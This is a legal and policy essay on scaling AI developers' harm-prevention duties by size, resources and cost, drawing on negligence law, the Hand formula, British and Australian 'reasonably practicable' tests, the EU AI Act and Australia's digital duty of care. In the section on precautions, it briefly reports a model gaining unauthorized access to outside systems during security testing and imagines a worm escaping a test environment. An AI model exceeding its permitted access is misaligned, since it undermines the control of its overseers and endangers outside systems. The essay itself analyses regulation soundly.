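# Scaling AI developers' duties to prevent harm by size, resources and cost

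## Background: duties to prevent harm and where size can count

Many laws require firms to take precautions against harm before anyone is hurt. Employers must guard dangerous machines, and food producers must keep contamination out of their plants. These laws apply to firms of very different sizes, and many adjust their requirements to a firm's size, its resources, or the cost of a precaution. Legislators must now decide whether to do the same for the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of these companies can have more than a hundred times the revenue of others.

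### Duties before harm and liability after it

A positive duty is a legal duty to act to prevent harm, and a firm can breach it before any harm occurs. For example, if an inspector finds a workshop running a metal press without its guard, the inspector can order the employer to stop it under a workplace safety statute such as Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the employer may face prosecution even if nobody has been hurt. Under the law of negligence, a worker has no claim until the press injures them. An injured worker who sues must establish that the employer owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of the required standard, that this breach caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Britain's Ministry of Justice backs, lists these four elements in a legal statement on AI harm, according to Mondaq's summary.

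Negligence law requires employers to act in advance. The Taskforce cites the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, which the employer cannot delegate. But a worker can claim damages for a missing guard only after being injured, whereas an inspector can act on it before anyone is hurt.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if lawmakers had to choose between regulating AI and relying on lawsuits, they should probably choose regulation. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Cases take years, and most settle before a court rules. Lawsuits work worst for very large harms, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic, the American firm that makes the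 Claude models, warned investors in its October 2026 share-offering prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the actual risk.

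This limit already makes liability depend on size, but unhelpfully, because the threat of damages stops working at a lower level of harm for smaller firms. An uninsured developer worth $50 million has the same $50 million to lose whether its model does $100 million of damage or $100 billion.

Lawsuits still have some advantages over regulation. A court can judge what adequate care was from the facts of the case, while a regulator has to write rules for a technology that may have changed by the time they apply. Lawsuits and regulation also reinforce each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

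### Achieving a result or taking adequate steps

"The press must carry a guard whenever it runs" is a duty to achieve a result, and an inspector can check compliance by looking for the guard. "The employer must take adequate steps to protect the operator" is a duty to make an adequate effort. If a worker removes the guard, against instructions and despite regular checks, and the press then runs, the employer has breached the first duty but may have met the second.

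Under English law, according to the Taskforce, a hospital trust that relies on another company's AI diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. In ordinary negligence, by contrast, liability depends on the defendant's conduct. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in early 2025, likewise defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct".

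A firm's size matters little under a duty of result, but it matters a great deal under a duty to take "adequate steps", because someone has to decide what is adequate for that firm. Common practice does not settle that question. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues recount, the court found a tugboat in breach for lacking a working radio receiver, although going without one was common, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

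A duty of result suits matters an AI developer controls, such as filing a report by a deadline. Nobody can yet guarantee that a capable model will never help a criminal, so the heavier obligations will mostly have to be duties to take adequate steps. Duties of this kind are also hardest to enforce when the obligations are heavy.

### What frontier developers do, and the precautions at issue

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, though each statute has its own definition. The firm trains a model by running an enormous computation over text and other data, then refines and tests it. It then either sells access to the model over the internet or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Developers also use new models internally, perhaps for long periods, so a model can be dangerous before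 its release.

Proposals for regulating this work often include five precautions. One is capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as write a computer worm. These tests carry their own risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a worm that escapes from a developer's test environment and spreads to millions of machines. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security testing.

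Securing model weights means preventing anyone from stealing the trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's control, and Kierans and colleagues list stolen models among the routes to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Monitoring means watching how customers use a model and cutting off those who abuse it. The developer has to pay staff to do this, and it loses sales when it cuts customers off. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control, because the model then runs on other people's machines.

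Incident reporting, which means telling an authority when something has gone wrong, costs little by comparison. Delayed release may be the most expensive precaution, but it can be partial. In November 2026, Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model and made one of them, Mythos 5.2, available to vetted organizations through verification programs (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

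The costs of these precautions depend on a developer's size in different ways. Testing one model for one danger costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size. Monitoring costs more as use grows, and a month's delay costs the most for the firm with the most customers waiting.

### Three places where size can count

Size can affect which developers a law covers. A law may apply only above a threshold, such as a certain revenue or amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

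Size can also affect what the law requires of the developers it covers. For instance, every developer might have to test for cyberattack capability, while only larger ones might have to pay outsiders to repeat the tests.

Finally, size can affect what a breach costs. A flat fine of $10 million equals less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, the same fine equals more than two weeks of revenue at the rate of early 2026. A turnover-based penalty removes that difference by capping the fine at a percentage of annual revenue.

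A drafter can use any of these without the others, and the choice matters when the measure of size is wrong. A firm wrongly classified as small would have no duty under an exemption, only part of the duty under lighter requirements, and the full duty but less incentive to comply if only the fine is smaller.

### Measuring a developer's size

Size can mean revenue, staff, users, research spending or training compute. Revenue looks the easiest to check, but until recently the public had little beyond press reports of "run rates", which project a full year's sales from a short recent period. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an amended version added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion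 valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the run rate had reached $81 billion by October 31.

The evidence on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is weaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly revenue figure to an unnamed person, and the annualized figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, publishes results for its AI business, and Gerut (2026) covered them in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

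Two Chinese developers of openly released models, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), are at the other end. MiniMax (2026) published unaudited half-year accounts. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives Z.ai's revenue in dollars and the annual recurring revenue that both firms claim.

| Developer | Latest reported revenue | Average per month | Annualized figure | Source |
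|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn (July–September 2026) | $5.7bn | $81bn (end of October) | Company filing, via Nolan and Khaleej Times |
| OpenAI | $10bn (July–September 2026) | $3.3bn | About $50bn (end of November) | Press reports: The Straits Times, EconoTimes |
| SpaceX, AI business | $7.6bn (July–September 2026) | $2.5bn | None given | Company results, via Gerut |
| Z.ai | $142m (January–June 2026) | $24m | $1.6bn (end of August) | Company results, via Ekonomim |
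| MiniMax | $117m (January–June 2026) | $19m | $800m (August) | MiniMax; Ekonomim |

Even a firm's revenue depends on how and when it is measured. Anthropic earned about 140 times as much as MiniMax in the first half of 2026, but on that summer's run rates the ratio was closer to 80. If a law covered firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Z.ai would fall well below the threshold if a regulator doubled its half-year revenue, but its August figure would be three times the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also historically calculated revenue differently, so a statute that uses the term has to define it. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) explains that SpaceX earns much of its AI revenue by renting data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, so its $7.6 billion in AI revenue is poor evidence of how widely its own models are used.

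Revenue also lags behind capability. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Yet in May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues named Anthropic among the handful of companies building highly powerful frontier systems. A rule based on the previous year's revenue, with the same $500 million threshold, would not have bound the company until 2026.

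The firms rank differently again by other measures. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, fewer than many supermarket chains. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reported that Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of the year, more than twice its revenue of 953.9 million. Z.ai's model platform had over 7.4 million registered users in August, most of whom can't have been paying much.

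Profit is an even worse guide to what a firm can afford, because a firm could truthfully tell a court that it loses money while having billions of dollars available. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter while it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. MiniMax also lost money while holding about $1.3 billion in cash, more than eleven times its half-year revenue.

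### Proportionate to the risk, or to the firm's means

Lawyers and legislators often say that a duty should be "proportionate", but the word has two meanings that can conflict. A duty can be risk-proportionate, requiring more where the danger is greater, or means-proportionate, requiring more of firms with more money, staff and expertise.

A workshop with four employees and a manufacturer with four thousand might use the same type of press. The danger to the operator is the same, so a risk-proportionate duty requires the same guard in both places. A means-proportionate duty might let the workshop fit a cheaper barrier or give it longer to comply. A rich company that only packs cardboard boxes would owe little under a risk-proportionate duty because its work poses little danger.

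The same split appears among AI developers. Z.ai said that its flagship model GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of code review and of finding software vulnerabilities, but lagged on more complex tests of exploiting them. If Z.ai's claim is right, a risk-proportionate law would require serious cyber evaluations and misuse safeguards from both companies, and perhaps somewhat more from Anthropic. A means-proportionate law could excuse Z.ai from much of that work, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

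Measures of size also divide into evidence of risk and evidence of means. Training compute and user numbers are mainly evidence of risk, because they bear on what a model can do and how many people it can reach. Revenue, cash and staff are mainly evidence of means, and research spending is evidence of both. A drafter who exempts firms with low revenue because they are "low-risk" is using a measure of means to judge risk.

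A duty can depend on the cost of a precaution without depending on the firm's means. A court can ask whether a $1 million precaution is worth taking for the danger it removes without considering the defendant's finances. Whether the defendant can afford $1 million is a separate question. If a law refers only to "taking account of cost", it is unclear which question the court should answer.

### The dispute over scaling

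One argument for giving every developer the same duty is that a computer worm does its victims the same damage whether its maker had five thousand employees or fifty. A uniform rule is also easier to check. Exemptions also affect companies that don't receive them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to take care, and a lightly regulated company would put the same pressure on its rivals.

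It is hard for a legislature to set one level of duty that suits all developers. Suppose a proper program of evaluations and security costs $20 million per half-year. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 and 17% of MiniMax's, and a start-up with no sales could not pay it. A legislature that requires the program may drive out small firms, including careful ones. If it instead sets the duty at what the smallest firms can afford, a company with $146.6 billion at hand has to do no more than they do.

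Scaling avoids that choice but creates two other risks. A fixed threshold can exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. A flexible standard, such as "adequate steps in view of the firm's resources", covers every firm, but it may turn each case into a dispute between the regulator and the company over the company's finances and engineering, and the company knows far more about both.

The case for exempting smaller firms depends largely on whether danger rises with size. If only rich firms can build dangerous models, exempting the others adds little risk. Anthropic's position in 2024 and Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3 are reasons to doubt that only rich firms can, although neither proves that a poor firm has built something catastrophic.

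People also disagree in principle about what a developer's lack of money should excuse. Withholding a model is itself a precaution, and it requires no staff or equipment, only a willingness to forgo sales. On the stricter view, a developer that can't afford to make its model safe can still withhold it, so lack of money doesn't excuse releasing it. The opposing view is that such a rule would reserve frontier AI for the few companies that are already rich.

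## Setting the standard by weighing cost against risk

A law that requires "adequate steps" needs a way to decide which steps are adequate. Some tests compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and give little or no weight to the firm's wealth. Courts developed these tests for ordinary accidents, such as runaway barges and rockfalls in mines.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and with someone aboard the barge could probably have been saved. In United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the 1932 judgment on the tugboat without a radio, reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability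 of an accident without it (P) and the loss if the accident happens (L). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

This version assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. Most precautions only lower it, so economists apply the formula at the margin, comparing the cost of each extra precaution with the reduction in expected loss it brings. Suppose a barge with nobody aboard has a 10% chance each year of breaking loose and causing a $100,000 loss. A daytime attendant costs $3,000 a year and cuts the chance to 4%, which lowers the expected loss by $6,000 a year, so the owner must hire one. Adding a night attendant costs another $3,000 but cuts the chance only from 4% to 2%, which lowers the expected loss by $2,000, so the owner need not hire one. A court that judged both shifts as a package would wrongly require both, because together they cost $6,000 and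 save $8,000.

Hand's court also left the night shift undecided, holding only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

The formula does not include the owner's wealth. A family with one barge and a company with three hundred owe the same care for each barge, although negligence law makes a few exceptions for people who did not create the danger. Courts seldom have figures to put into the formula and usually weigh the same factors without numbers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists these factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

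### Reasonably practicable and gross disproportion

British safety law also compares cost with risk, but it gives safety more weight. This approach comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. A 1911 statute required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had to prop up only the roads that needed it, and that the Board had not proved that the exception applied to this one.

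Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh a risk against the "money, time or trouble" of averting it. The owner may omit the precaution only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is insignificant by comparison. The owner must make the comparison before the accident, based on what it could have known then.

In Hand's terms, Asquith's test requires a firm to take a precaution unless B is greater than k × P × L, where P is now the reduction in probability and k is well above 1. The night attendant on the barge costs one and a half times what the owner saves by hiring one. Under Hand's formula the owner need not hire one, but under Asquith's test the owner very probably must, since one and a half times is hardly a gross disproportion. If the attendant cost $50,000, or 25 times the saving, the owner could probably do without one under either test.

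The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the phrase to workplaces across Britain. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business may endanger. The Act does not define the phrase, so inspectors and courts have relied on Edwards for its meaning, which leaves the gross disproportion test open to challenge. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance criticized the test as an unjustified gloss on the statute's words. Drafters who want the test to apply should therefore write it into the statute.

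Section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, a template that most Australian states and territories have adopted, defines "reasonably practicable" by listing matters to consider in a deliberate order. An employer first considers how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, then what it knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the danger and the ways of reducing it. Next it considers which of those ways are available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer therefore can't start from its safety budget and choose measures to fit it, or plead ignorance of a danger it should have looked into.

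No court has fixed a general value for k. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the 1974 Act, gives an example in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE values each death prevented at about £1.34 million, with lower values for injuries, and multiplies the total by the chance of an explosion and by the plant's 25-year life. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth about £9,300. HSE multiplies this by ten because an explosion would hurt so many people, and concludes that the operator might have to spend up to about £93,000. It considers a factor above ten unlikely.

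The sum for preventing 20 deaths is only £93,000 because the probability of those deaths is low. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the same method would give £9.3 million.

### What regulators say about ability to pay

HSE's guidance to its staff states that a firm's ability to afford a measure is not a legitimate factor in assessing the measure's cost. Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the model Act, takes the same position in *How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable to Meet a Health and Safety Duty* (2013). A business can't give people less protection because its finances are weaker than another's. If it can't afford a precaution that the test requires, it should not engage in the activity that creates the risk.

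If applied to AI, that guidance would settle the dispute about a developer that can't pay to make its model safe by requiring the developer to withhold the model. Neither regulator was writing about AI, and guidance does not bind a court. But workshops and building firms have operated under this rule for years, so it was not devised to keep small AI companies out.

A developer's wealth doesn't raise the standard either. If a measure costs $500 million and prevents $1 million of expected loss, Anthropic may omit it, just as a start-up may. A legislature that wants the richest developers to do more because they can afford more needs to add to this test or use a different one.

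A test that ignores wealth can still require more of larger companies, because the same precaution prevents more harm when a company has more users. Suppose that fraud-detection software costs any chatbot company $2 million a year and prevents ten cents of loss per user. A company with 100 million users would prevent $10 million of loss, so it must buy the software. A company with one million users would spend the same $2 million to prevent only $100,000 of loss, so it has a good argument for going without.

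Requiring less of a company with fewer users works for harms that grow with use, but it works badly for a disaster that one customer could cause. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can sign up with a small company as easily as with a large one, so having few users would give the small company little excuse for weaker safeguards against that danger.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's government modelled its draft duty for online services on the workplace test. The proposal grew out of Delia Rickard's review of the country's Online Safety Act, which recommended a duty to take "reasonable steps" against foreseeable harms, as quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The government announced a digital duty of care in November 2024 and set out its approach in a May paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). It published an exposure draft, a bill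 released for comment, on 8 September, and according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) the public had until 22 September to respond.

Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026) reports a Senate vote of 36 to 23. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the duty takes effect in a year and replaces a patchwork of online codes of conduct.

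The Australian Government's September exposure draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 25H defined that phrase almost exactly as section 18 of the workplace law does. A firm had to weigh how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, what the firm knew or ought to have known, and which measures were available and suitable. As under the workplace law, the firm considered cost only after that, including whether it was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

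The draft also required a firm to consider how a measure would affect the privacy that an ordinary reasonable person would expect, including whether the effect was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A firm that declined to scan every private message could therefore cite the harm to its users' privacy as well as its own costs.

Section 25H did not mention the firm's size or resources. But it required firms to weigh "all relevant matters including" those it listed, so a struggling company could have argued that its finances were relevant too. Safe Work Australia's guidance on the nearly identical workplace definition is a strong argument against that reading, though a sentence in the statute excluding ability to pay would be stronger.

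The draft also required every provider, as a minimum, to assess the risks of its service in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could introduce new risks. The assessment had to cover all reasonably foreseeable risks and state how effective the provider expected its measures to be, and why. The provider had to keep it for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, within 30 days of a request. This duty was not limited to what was "reasonably practicable", so a small provider could not cite cost as a reason for having no assessment.

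The bill changed after September, so the test in section 25H is not a safe guide to the law as passed. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), discusses the matters to weigh under proposed section 26A, which in September covered risk assessments. The report treats privacy and cost under separate headings. Privacy seems to have been removed from the matters to weigh. According to Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'*, Google complained to the committee's inquiry that the bill before parliament removed privacy from what services could consider when judging their own compliance.

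The main obligation may also have changed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the final law as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". Biometric Update paraphrases the duty as taking reasonable steps against foreseeable harms, so the quotation is better evidence of the wording.

If "appropriate action" did replace "so far as is reasonably practicable", the duty lost a phrase that courts have been interpreting since the 1940s and know favours safety. "Appropriate" has no such history, so how far the test still favours safety would depend on the list of matters that accompanies it. The committee's headings suggest that cost was still on that list in November, but there is no comparable sign that size or resources had been added. Anyone applying the duty should start from the enacted text and its explanatory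 memorandum, and treat section 25H as evidence of how the government first adapted the workplace test.

One of the industry's complaints was that the standard is uncertain. Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI, which represents internet companies, said the law "remains too vague" for businesses to know how to comply, Daily Maverick reported. DIGI has a stake in the matter, since its members include companies that the law binds, and most large technology firms opposed the bill. But the same objection applies to any standard that depends on weighing cost against risk. In workplace law, it was resolved over decades through cases and guidance, which the digital duty doesn't yet have.

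*Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) lists AI chatbots among the services the new law covers. The September draft was more specific, covering any service that lets users generate material with AI and then share it through another online service, such as a hosting service. The duty fell on whoever provided the AI service or could control it from day to day.

Training a model is not such a service. Under the September text, a developer would owe the duty for a chatbot it runs itself, but not for another company's chatbot that uses a model the developer trained and licensed out, unless the developer could also control that chatbot day to day.

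The draft limited the duty further by covering only harms from online material and conduct. Its list of seriously harmful material included encouragement of suicide, support for terrorist organizations and instructions for committing a crime. A chatbot's explanation of how to break into a bank's network could count as such material. The theft of a model's weights, or an accident with a model still in internal testing, would be hard to fit into the harms the draft covered. So the Australian duty mainly concerns how a developer monitors its public service and what it tests before changing that service, and has much less to do with security inside the company.

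**Exemptions for low-risk services.** The draft let the minister make rules exempting a service, or a class of services, from some or all of the duty, but it contained no general exemption for small firms. Before granting an exemption, the minister had to seek the eSafety Commissioner's advice and be satisfied that the service posed little risk to users in Australia or that Australians made little use of it. An exemption could carry conditions. It could also be limited to part of the duty, and the draft gave the example of exempting a service only from risk assessments.

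These criteria concern risk and use, so a rich company's harmless drawing app could qualify while a poor company's popular and dangerous chatbot could not. Their weakness is that meeting either one is enough. A chatbot with 300 Australian users would satisfy the second even if it gave all of them competent instructions for making a weapon, though the minister would still have discretion to refuse. For AI services with severe risks, a drafter should require both low risk and low use.

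### "As far as possible" or "reasonable" in the EU AI Act

Some safety laws don't mention cost. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Read literally, that standard would require the barge owner to hire a third attendant who costs $3,000 and saves $100. Under Edwards, the owner would almost certainly be excused from hiring the attendant because the cost is thirty times the benefit.

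In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the Commission's wording, "as far as possible", was unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred European Parliament amendments that introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. More money or time can make almost any system a little safer, so a provider under the Commission's wording might never know when it had done enough. They also argued that judgments of acceptable risk involve values, and that a reasonableness test makes this explicit.

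The argument for the stricter wording is that companies will use cost as an excuse if they are allowed to. European medical-device law once took the stricter approach. The 2012 European edition of EN ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for devices, stated that the law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it as reducing risk without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Manufacturers can therefore stop when further measures would worsen that balance for patients, but not because the measures would strain their budget.

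The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, mixes the two approaches. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". It covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The text supports a regulator who argues that a feasible design change is compulsory whatever it costs, but it also supports a provider who replies that it cannot reasonably mitigate a risk if only a ruinously expensive redesign would remove it.

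An earlier case suggests that European judges would not insist on the strictest reading. The Commission sued the United Kingdom over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, arguing that they fell short of an EU directive requiring employers to ensure safety in every aspect related to work. In 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved its case. The judgment did not read a cost limit into every absolute-sounding duty, so a drafter who wants one should still write it in. The wording matters most to a frontier developer when precautions are expensive. A duty to act "as far as possible" could require a delay of years for a trivial gain in safety, while a reasonableness test would require somebody to estimate the gain.

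### When probability and loss are poorly known

HSE's chemical plant example depends on a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers can defend that figure because they have records of many past valve and tank failures. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not, and the kind of catastrophe that worries legislators has not happened before. An insurance premium would normally offer a second estimate, since insurers have to estimate P and L to set one, but Anthropic's warning about insurers suggests that there may be no premium.

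The gap can decide a case. Suppose that a program of evaluations and security costs $20 million, and that the disaster it guards against would cost $100 billion. The regulator's expert testifies that the program lowers the probability of disaster by 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth $100 million. The developer's expert says 1 in 100,000, which makes it worth $1 million. A gross disproportion test doesn't help much here. Even if it required spending up to ten times the expected benefit, the estimate from the developer's expert would justify only $10 million, so the outcome still depends on which expert the court believes.

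A court can make some progress by turning the calculation around. It can start from the cost and ask how large the reduction in probability would have to be for the precaution to be worth taking. For a loss of $100 billion, the answers are these:

| Cost of the precaution | Reduction needed under the Hand formula | Reduction needed with a disproportion factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
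| $20 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Experts who disagree widely about P, the probability of harm, may still agree that a $200,000 test for a known danger lowers it by more than 1 in 500,000. The developer must then run the test, and nobody has to settle on a value of P. The method is less helpful for a delayed release that costs $1 billion, because serious people could disagree about whether the delay lowers the probability by more than 1 in 100. It therefore works better for cheap precautions than for expensive ones, which developers are most likely to resist.

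HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives more weight to the possible consequences of a risk as its likelihood becomes less certain, and uses credible scenarios in place of failure records. This prevents a firm from treating an unknown risk as a small one. But when the possible loss is enormous, a regulator could justify nearly any precaution with a scenario that nobody can disprove. For example, if a court accepts an estimated loss of $100 trillion, reducing its probability by one in a million is worth $100 million. A drafter who adopts this approach therefore has to say what makes a scenario credible.

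The requirement to consider what a firm "ought reasonably to know" gives better support. A developer that hasn't tested whether its model can write a computer worm can't credibly claim that the probability of harm is low. Testing becomes part of the duty because the firm needs the result to weigh cost against risk. The value of testing depends on who does it. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society told the Senate inquiry that certified people should carry out the digital duty's risk assessments, to keep them from becoming a "box-ticking exercise". The society represents technology workers and would gain from such a rule, but its point is sound, because a regulator can't weigh a probability that an unqualified employee made up. Even a good test can show that a model is able to write a worm, but not how likely somebody is to ask for one and release it.

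Competition makes the comparison even harder, because the formula counts only the reduction in risk from one firm's precaution. If a rival already offers a model with the same dangerous ability and no safeguards, a developer can argue that its own safeguards prevent almost nothing, because a criminal will use the rival's model instead. Every developer could make this argument about the others, and a court that accepted it might excuse them all. A statute can block the argument by requiring each developer to assess its model as though no other source of the same help existed. However, some firms will then pay for precautions that do little good until their rivals take them too.

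In established industries, inspectors avoid many of these calculations by expecting firms to follow recognized good practice, and they use cost-benefit analysis mainly for cases that good practice doesn't cover. Frontier AI has less established practice to follow. A handful of companies largely determine what is normal, and the tugboat case shows that a whole industry can fall short. A legislature could instead name in the statute the inexpensive precautions that pass the test on any credible estimate, and require weighing cost against risk only for the expensive ones. Disputes about long delays would still reach the courts, and the two experts would still disagree as much as before.

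## Setting the standard by the firm's size and resources

Under the tests in the previous section, a rich firm and a poor firm that face the same risk owe the same precautions. Some laws also require the court or regulator to consider the firm's resources, such as money and staff. Parliaments have passed such laws on sexual harassment and illegal online content, and judges have developed similar rules for bush fires and police protection.

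### Section 47C of Australia's Sex Discrimination Act

Australian employers have long been liable when their staff sexually harass someone at work, unless the employer took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Whether the employer had taken those steps became an issue only after harassment had happened. In December 2022 Parliament added a positive duty, section 47C of the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, which requires employers and other businesses to take "reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate, as far as possible," sexual harassment, sex discrimination and related conduct at work (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

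An employer must aim to eliminate harassment "as far as possible", not just reduce it to a tolerable level. But its measures only have to be "reasonable and proportionate", so it doesn't have to take every measure that might reduce harassment a little further. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "as far as possible" without a similar limit.

Subsection 6 lists what a court or regulator must take into account:

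- the size, nature and circumstances of the business
- its resources, "whether financial or otherwise"
- the practicability and cost of the measures
- any other relevant matter.

A firm can have the resources for a measure and still find it impracticable. A café with six staff might find it impracticable to appoint a complaints officer who is independent of the owner, however rich she is, because all six work beside her every day. A mining company with six thousand workers could easily find someone independent and afford the salary.

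The subsection doesn't rank these matters, whereas section 18 of Australia's model workplace safety law puts cost last and refers to whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The subsection also omits the likelihood and severity of the harm. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which enforces the duty, still treats risk as part of a business's "nature and circumstances", so it expects more of workplaces where one gender dominates or staff deal constantly with customers. A drafter writing about AI should list risk expressly, because a developer could otherwise argue that its small budget matters more than a risk the statute doesn't mention.

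Subsection 7 leaves an employer's duties under workplace safety law unchanged, and both laws can apply to the same harassment. Section 47C makes an employer's resources relevant, but Safe Work Australia says that inability to pay is no excuse under safety law. Kavanagh and Beveridge (2023) report in *Positive Duty for Sexual Harassment* that the government, in its explanatory memorandum, expected both laws to require the same conduct. If so, an employer with little money gains little from the resources factor, since safety law will require the same measures anyway.

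The memorandum also recommends the older cases on "all reasonable steps" as guidance. In Gilroy v Angelov (2000), the Federal Court accepted that a small employer may find it harder than a large one to set up a satisfactory system against harassment, but added that the statute did not distinguish between them and that anyone who employs people takes on legal responsibilities. In Johanson v Michael Blackledge Meats (2001), a federal magistrate said that what is reasonable for a large corporation may not be reasonable for a butcher's shop, but that every employer must take some steps.

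### What a small and a large employer must do

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *A Quick Guide for Complying with the Positive Duty* describes small employers as those with fewer than 20 workers and large ones as those with more than 200. These numbers are only a starting point for judging what is reasonable. The duty has no size threshold, so it binds even a self-employed person with no workers, as far as it can apply to them.

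The Commission expects every employer to have measures under seven standards, which range from leadership and workplace culture to handling complaints and monitoring results. Size mostly affects how formal those measures are. The owner of a small business can tell new staff what behaviour she expects, discuss it in team meetings, and put up a poster for customers. A larger company might write the same expectations into employment contracts, require its clients and suppliers to follow its policy, and tie managers' pay to their behaviour. A firm with little human-resources expertise may not have to offer sophisticated advice and support, but it may still need a way for workers to report harassment.

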